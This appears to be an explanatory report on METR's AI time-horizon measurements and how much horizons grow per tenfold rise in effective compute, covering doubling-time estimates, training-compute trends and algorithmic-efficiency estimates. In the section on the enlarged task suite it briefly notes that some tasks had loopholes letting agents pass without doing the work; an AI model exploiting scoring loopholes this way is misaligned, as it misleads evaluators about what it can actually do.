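# How much AI time horizons grow for each tenfold increase in effective compute

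## What time horizons and effective compute measure

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by the time a skilled human needs for the same task. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through many steps in a row. Effective compute is the computing power a developer spends on training the model, adjusted upward for better methods and data. Both have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Comparing their growth rates gives the factor by which the time horizon lengthens each time effective compute rises tenfold. Forecasting AI agents from plans for chips and data centres requires knowing whether this factor stays constant.

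### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right. These scores are hard to compare between models of very different ability, because GPT-2, released in 2019, scores zero on a test that separates recent models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts all the models on one scale by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

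The time horizon measurements started with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing custom graphics processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Every task comes with a program that scores the result.

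METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete most of the tasks while being timed, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR excludes failed attempts because many people seemed to fail for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as giving up early when the pay scheme rewarded moving on. Kwa and colleagues expect this to make some of the longest tasks look shorter than they are. METR's researchers estimate the length of tasks that have no reliable human time, which are most often the long ones. Of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite that METR (2026) announced in January, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR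 had timed humans on only five of those.

The agents attempt the same tasks, typically eight times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR summarises the decline, separately for each agent, with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly fit to probabilities. One way to write it is

log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(t)

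where t is the human time for the task in minutes. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they equal zero when the two are equally likely. The fit supplies a and b, and b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting the left side to zero gives log₂(t) = a/b, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

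Suppose the fit for some agent gives a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. Then a/b is 7, and the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, a little over two hours. For a 16-minute task, log₂(t) is 4, the log-odds are 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8, and the chance of success is 86%. For a 512-minute task, about eight and a half hours, the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is 23%. The same curve gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, whose natural logarithm is about 1.39, and solving 1.39 = 4.2 − 0.6 · log₂(t) gives about 26 minutes. That is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

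The curve has only two fitted parameters to cover tasks from seconds to days, so it can behave oddly. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and changed its few failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and for a model this capable, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Because both horizons come from the same curve, the 80% horizon is a weak check on the 50% horizon.

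### What a 50% horizon does and does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements. Stringing short tasks together does not make a longer one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up.

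The 50% success rate is an average over tasks on which a model's results vary widely. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager therefore could not assume even odds of usable work on any given task under two hours without knowing which kind of task it was. METR (2026) also pointed out, in a January note on the limits of the measure, that some jobs are only worth automating at 98% reliability or more.

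A time horizon also depends on whose time is measured. METR times people who are competent but new to the problem, like a contractor or a recent hire. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with METR staff on a handful of real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. So a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of an outsider's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

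The figure also describes only one kind of work. Using the same method, METR found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. The available tasks also limit how long a horizon can be measured, and METR regarded any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with the suite it introduced in January. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Progress on tasks that a program can score may carry over only partly to work such as designing evaluations.

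The horizon of any single model is a rough estimate because it depends so much on the choice of tasks and people. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The growth of the horizon from one model to the next is more certain, because models share most of the error. For example, a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon, but if it raises them all by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes with task length could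 distort the growth rate, for instance if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the simplest input measure: the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train one model. It excludes the developer's other experiments and the compute that the finished model uses while working on a task.

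Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods and data cut the training compute needed for the same performance. If developers needed 10²⁵ operations to reach some test score last year and need a third of that today, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) prefers the term "software progress" rather than "algorithmic efficiency", because most of the gain may come from better training data.

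Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with efficiency set to 1 in some reference year. If a developer uses ten times the training compute of the reference year, with methods three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Training an equally capable model with the old methods would take thirty times the reference year's compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared the compute used to train 2018 models with the compute needed to scale up 2012 methods to the same capabilities. They estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018.

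A model's developer can count the operations used to train it, but effective compute has to be inferred, and the estimate depends on which measure of performance is held fixed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) raises this difficulty when discussing the use of effective compute in regulation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) holds fixed how well a model predicts text. An improvement that mainly helps agents keep going through a long task might barely affect text prediction, in which case this method would understate the growth in effective compute that matters for time horizons.

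A single efficiency factor also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which need not be true. Ho describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. When gains grow with scale like this, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from using more compute, so the split between compute and efficiency is partly a matter of convention.

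### Dividing one growth rate by the other

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, and the thirtyfold increase above is about one and a half. Orders of magnitude add when factors multiply, so a quantity growing exponentially gains the same number of them every year. Doublings also add, and about 3.3 of them make one order of magnitude.

Dividing the growth rate of the time horizon by that of effective compute gives the gain per tenfold, which is how much the horizon grows for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizon doubles twice a year and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then goes with two doublings of the horizon, a fourfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year instead, each tenfold increase would go with only one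 doubling. A constant multiplicative error in either quantity, such as horizons that are all twice too long, doesn't change the gain per tenfold.

Dividing the growth rate of time horizons by that of effective compute does not show that compute causes the longer horizons. The ratio is constant for any two exponential trends, even unrelated ones. Saying more requires a model of how AI improves, or an experiment that varies compute while holding methods fixed.

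Two things to establish are whether a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies a horizon of hours by as much as it once multiplied a horizon of seconds, and whether horizons have grown faster since 2024 than growth in effective compute would predict. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth from 2024 on. If effective compute also grew proportionally faster, the gain per tenfold increase would be unchanged. If it did not, either each tenfold increase now multiplies the horizon by more than it did before, or something not usually counted as an input is lengthening the horizon.

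How much time horizons grow for each tenfold increase in effective compute determines how far a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress in AI agents. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on compute for experiments. In this model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Spending in line with OpenAI's own projections would delay agents that complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by seven years.

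## How fast time horizons have grown

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported the seven-month doubling time in March 2025, when the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Two more doublings by May 2026 would have brought the leading horizon to 3 hours 20 minutes. That month, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Even the bottom of the interval is more than twice the 3 hours 20 minutes expected from the seven-month trend, so horizons have clearly grown faster than that trend since early 2025. How much faster depends on the period, the tasks and how METR fits its curves.

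### METR's estimates

In January 2026 METR published doubling times from both its first task suite and the enlarged suite, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. The table gives confidence intervals in brackets where METR supplied them. It supplied none for models released since 2024.

| Models released | First suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) | Yearly growth under 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
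| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The match in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because the second figure, 196 days, still relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, and none from before 2023.

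The periods in the table also overlap. The figure for 2019 onwards includes the fast recent years, so growth before 2024 was probably slower than one doubling in 196 days. Comparing 89 days with 196 therefore understates any acceleration. Because doublings compound, shortening the doubling time from 131 days to 89 raises yearly growth from sevenfold to seventeenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, settles on a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, which is tenfold growth a year.

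### Why new tasks changed the growth rate

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth when it enlarged its task suite, although it was measuring mostly the same models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let agents pass without doing the work. On the new suite, the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%.

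Shifts of this size change the estimated growth rate considerably. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after the first version of GPT-4. On the old suite, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes to 138 over that period, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On the new suite, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 214, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months.

GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take people minutes, and GPT-5's on tasks that take hours. If the new short tasks are harder for agents than old tasks of the same length, or the new long tasks are easier, the trend steepens even though no model has changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably do differ slightly in difficulty in a way like this. METR also switched to new software for running the agents at the same time, but this made little difference. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes with the old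 software and 57 minutes with the new, and OpenAI's o3 had horizons of 116 and 119 minutes.

METR considers the new suite an improvement. It has twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, and with it the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 21 hours to 12. But METR had timed people on only five of the long tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of all tasks with estimated lengths at 29%. METR calculated in its March note on modelling choices that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

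Errors this large probably make recent growth look too fast. The tasks with the longest estimated lengths tend to be shorter than estimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated it. These overestimates raise the measured horizons of the strongest models but hardly change those of weaker models, which fail these tasks anyway.

### Horizons beyond eight hours

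A mistake in METR's curve fitting worked in the same direction. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. This tends to lengthen the 50% horizon of a strong model and shorten that of a weak one. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At one doubling every 89 days, 20% is about a month's progress, which is small compared with two years of growth. METR published its January figures before the correction, so their growth rates are probably a little too high.

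By then the suite had few tasks left that the best models could not do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled a January forecast whose median was that the longest measured horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, at about five hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

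METR's March note shows how much Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon changes under other reasonable assumptions. Adjusting for noise in the task lengths lowers the estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes. Also excluding the publicly available tasks, on which the model did unusually well, lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes.

These changes make a big difference to one model's horizon but a much smaller one to the growth rate, because horizons had already doubled about seven times since the spring of 2024. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, has a horizon of about five minutes on the new suite. Growth from there to 12 hours by February 2026 means a doubling every 88 days. The doubling time is 97 days if the endpoint is 7 hours 38 minutes, and 105 days if it is 5 hours 20 minutes. The starting point matters about as much, since GPT-4o's interval runs from 3 to 10 minutes. Still, all of these doubling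 times are at most slightly more than half the long-run figure.

Mythos Preview adds little evidence about how fast horizons double. Its horizon is at the limit of what METR's task suite could reliably measure, and METR published it only 11 weeks after Opus 4.6's. In 11 weeks, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would grow to 22 hours if horizons doubled every 89 days, or to 16 hours if they doubled every 196 days. Both values are well inside Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. As of September, METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

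The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. This is between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. The task suite had changed again, and the lengths of the added long tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America. A doubling time also depends on which models it starts from, so the difference between January's 89 days and the update's 110 does not show that growth slowed. METR's three suites give different doubling times for recent growth, but none is close to the old seven months.

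### Whether growth sped up in 2024

In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, although the rate for 2023 to 2025 was then within 11% of the long-run rate. *METR Time Horizons* calls this suspicion speculative at the time because only six data points supported it. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. By these estimates, most of the speed-up came in 2025.

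Anyone who searches noisy data for a point where growth speeds up will find one, and growth measured from that point tends to look too fast because the search favours a low starting point. A fairer test uses only models released after Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility of faster growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they had then, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite. Opus 4.6, released a little under a year later, has a horizon of 12 hours, which implies one doubling every 97 days. The most pessimistic figure above, 5 hours 20 minutes, implies one every 143 days. The later evidence favours faster growth, though this comparison uses only two models.

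Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more formally. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to METR's horizons and three other measures of capability, mostly using models from 2023 onwards. It fitted each curve to models released before a cut-off date, checked how well the curve predicted models released over the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process. Separate trends for reasoning models (which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer) and all other models predicted METR's horizons better than a single exponential did. Across the measures that accelerated, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

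Splitting models by type removes the need to search for the date of a break. But several curves that steepen gradually also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely, and it remains unclear whether there was a sharp break in 2024 or a longer acceleration. There had been less sign of either a year earlier. In March 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbolic curve, on which growth keeps getting faster.

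The choice of tasks could still account for some of the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI agents, and the leading models' time horizons crossed this range between 2024 and early 2025. Errors in the human times are a less likely explanation. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10%, so 89 days would become 98 at most. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested, the human times for long tasks would be too short and the true growth would be faster than measured.

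Time horizons have also grown fast on tasks other than METR's own. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months across science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were much shorter but growing at similar rates. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months.

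### The 80% horizon

If agents had become better at long tasks generally, 80% horizons should have grown about as fast as 50% horizons. METR describes the two trends as very similar. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* disagreed about the latest models. One read the 80% chart as showing a standstill after GPT-4, then rapid improvement, then a return to the earlier slope after o3, which came out in April 2025. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with a fifth for a typical model.

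On a logistic curve, the 50% horizon is 2^(1.39/b) times the 80% horizon, where b is the steepness of the curve. METR fits b separately for each model, so the few easy tasks that Opus 4.6 failed flatten its curve and widen the gap between its two horizons. Noise in the task lengths also widens the gap for the most capable models.

In its March note, METR also tried a version with one steepness for all models. It predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the alternatives did, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes. This version forces both horizons to have the same doubling time, so it cannot show whether reliability has lagged behind. But its accuracy suggests that most of the differences in steepness between models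 are noise. The gap at 80% is therefore weak evidence that growth has slowed, and better evidence that the 50% horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 was too high.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a check that does not depend on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI fits it to results from many benchmarks, estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Steady growth in ECI corresponds to a steady doubling time for horizons, because ECI, like the logarithm of the horizon, is roughly linear in time.

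Epoch estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until the trend changed in 2024, and by about 15 points a year afterwards. This acceleration came at about the same time as the one METR measured, which is good evidence that mistakes in task lengths did not create METR's result. It does not rule out a bias towards certain kinds of work. Epoch warned that the measures on which it found acceleration lean towards programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth measure Epoch tested was based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

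The ECI has kept up its faster pace and may have sped up again. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 24 points higher than GPT-5 scored 15 months earlier. That is a rise of about 19 points a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic alone, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. One company can outpace the overall trend for a while by catching up with its rivals.

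## How fast effective compute has grown

Effective compute may also have grown faster since 2024, which could explain the faster growth of time horizons. This is hard to check, partly because developers often keep their training compute secret.

### Training compute

In 2022, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable AI models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It repeated the analysis in 2024 with many newer models and recommended summarizing the recent trend as growth of four to five times a year. The rate was similar for notable models overall, the largest models, and the top models of individual companies.

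The current estimate is at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for the largest language models at fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six). That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Higher spending and better chips account for this rate fairly well. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power a dollar of chips buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, which together give 5.2-fold growth. Some of the extra money paid for longer training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027.

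Estimates for individual models, including those on METR's chart, are much less certain. Epoch AI estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, based on comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and considers anything from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ plausible. It labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and bases it largely on comparisons with other models.

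Even less is known about the compute used to train the newest models. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 followed about five months later with roughly 5 × 10²⁶, and in mid-2026 it was still the largest known training run. If the largest run had grown fivefold in the following year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷. So either the models with the longest horizons in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, used no more compute than Grok 4, or their compute is not public.

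Some evidence suggests that growth did pause. GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, according to Ho. It also used less than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI focused on post-training (further training after a model has learned to predict text) and applied it to a smaller model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, the fivefold average overstates the growth of training compute in a year when horizons grew unusually fast.

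### One training run, one developer and the world's chips

The final training run takes up only a small part of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data, and on models they never released. The final run's share of operations is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

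OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year, and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, OpenAI's total compute is growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to the growth rate for single training runs.

The world's supply of AI chips is growing much more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year Epoch AI measured. The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the total because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch points out that once they use most of the world's AI compute, the growth of their compute will depend on how fast manufacturers make chips.

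Chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, while the compute used in training runs grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude. Dividing the same horizon growth by the growth in chip sales instead of training compute would therefore give a much higher gain per tenfold increase. Efficiency estimates describe compute savings in a single training run, so they should be multiplied by the compute of a single run.

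### Estimating efficiency from text prediction

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates efficiency by adding time to a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates that depend on α and β.

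The scaling law describes a single training method. To account for better methods, the study assumes that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by one constant factor and its data by another. Effective size becomes N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year and a is the yearly rate of progress. Effective data has the same form but its own rate. Putting both into the scaling law gives a formula that predicts loss from size, data and date. Fitting that formula to real models gives the two rates.

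The last step combines the growth rates of effective model size and effective data into a single rate for effective compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is model size and D is the amount of training data, so the two rates add. To use invented numbers, if better methods doubled effective size every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months without any extra hardware, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

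The study fitted the formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their results on Wikipedia articles and an older standard collection of text. It found that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals growth of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to threefold, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for its range of two to six times a year, so this is probably the same evidence.

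The study compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Versions in which α and β changed over time predicted almost as well as the chosen one. In those versions, the saving from better methods depends on how much compute a developer uses. The data could not show which kind of progress had happened.

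A more serious weakness is that compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Ho, who led the study, has since called this assumption clearly false and accepted that correcting for it might make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Improvements that all developers shared came to only 7.5-fold, while training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, shared progress supplied about a fifth of the combined growth.

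The threefold estimate also excludes post-training, because the study covers only the initial training on text. Much of what makes a model a good agent comes from post-training.

### Estimates from benchmarks and prices

Benchmark scores do reflect post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used them to estimate efficiency with the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 38 benchmarks and no information about time or compute. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

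C = k · ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each generation with one recipe. On average, k was 0.168. They used this value to calculate b for every other model, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Matching a year of that improvement with compute alone would require ln(F) to rise by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. That is about a sixfold increase in compute, so efficiency rose about sixfold a year.

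Most of the uncertainty is in k, which is estimated from four models in each generation. The first two generations imply efficiency gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. The intervals for the three generations range from no gain to fiftyfold. Using the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

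*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a far higher rate by measuring how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. A developer catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into that stronger model. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from, so the sixtyfold figure is a poor guide to how fast their effective compute grows.

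Prices give a lower figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score with openly available models, which removes the effect of changing profit margins. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it finds that the cost falls about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools this estimate with the one from text prediction because the two agree. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the price of using a model reflects the cost of running it, and a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train.

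Ho's own best guess in 2026, counting post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. One reason to guess more than threefold is reasoning models. Ho lists an estimate that the early ones were equivalent to about a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But a single change that large may not happen every year.

Ho also gives a reason to doubt that efficiency has grown tenfold a year over the long run. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly growth would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. The two designs do not look different enough for that, though better training data might explain much of the gap. A direct comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 suggests a lower rate of two to five times a year, since the newer model took about as much compute to train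 and does much better on a general knowledge test. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume the same efficiency factor at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than half. Together they made a modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

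Later refinements to the Transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested, unlike the switch from the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, and the other innovations they included by 2.6. Together, these reductions multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same innovations might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 20.

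The factor of 352 comes from extending the LSTM's trend across about five orders of magnitude, so it could be far off. But if the efficiency gain grows with scale at all, "training compute times efficiency" doesn't have a single value.

Suppose an old training method and a new one work equally well at 10²² operations, but at 10²⁴ the new one needs only a tenth of the compute the old one would need for the same performance. A developer trains one model with the old method and 10²² operations, and later trains a second with the new method and 10²⁴. Matching the second model with the old method would take 10²⁵ operations, so effective compute, measured in old-method operations, has grown a thousandfold. The added compute accounts for a factor of 100 and the more efficient method for a factor of 10.

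Measured in new-method operations, the first model's effective compute is 10²², because the methods are equally good at that scale, and the second model's is 10²⁴. By this measure, effective compute has risen only a hundredfold and efficiency has not improved. If the time horizon rose eightfold between the two models, it grew by a factor of 2 per tenfold increase in effective compute by the first measure and 2.8 by the second, and both figures are correct.

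The same problem arises with real methods. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern Transformers, all using one further innovation, trained with ever more compute. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of Transformers without the innovation. The gain in time horizon per tenfold increase in effective compute therefore depends on the reference method, and comparing two periods requires using the same reference for both.

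Scale dependence also changes what would happen if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so capabilities would eventually level off without more compute. But the paper also notes that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. With compute fixed, they might look for other kinds of improvement.

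### The circularity problem

If a researcher infers the growth of effective compute from horizon growth, dividing horizon growth by that estimate only gives back the ratio the researcher assumed.

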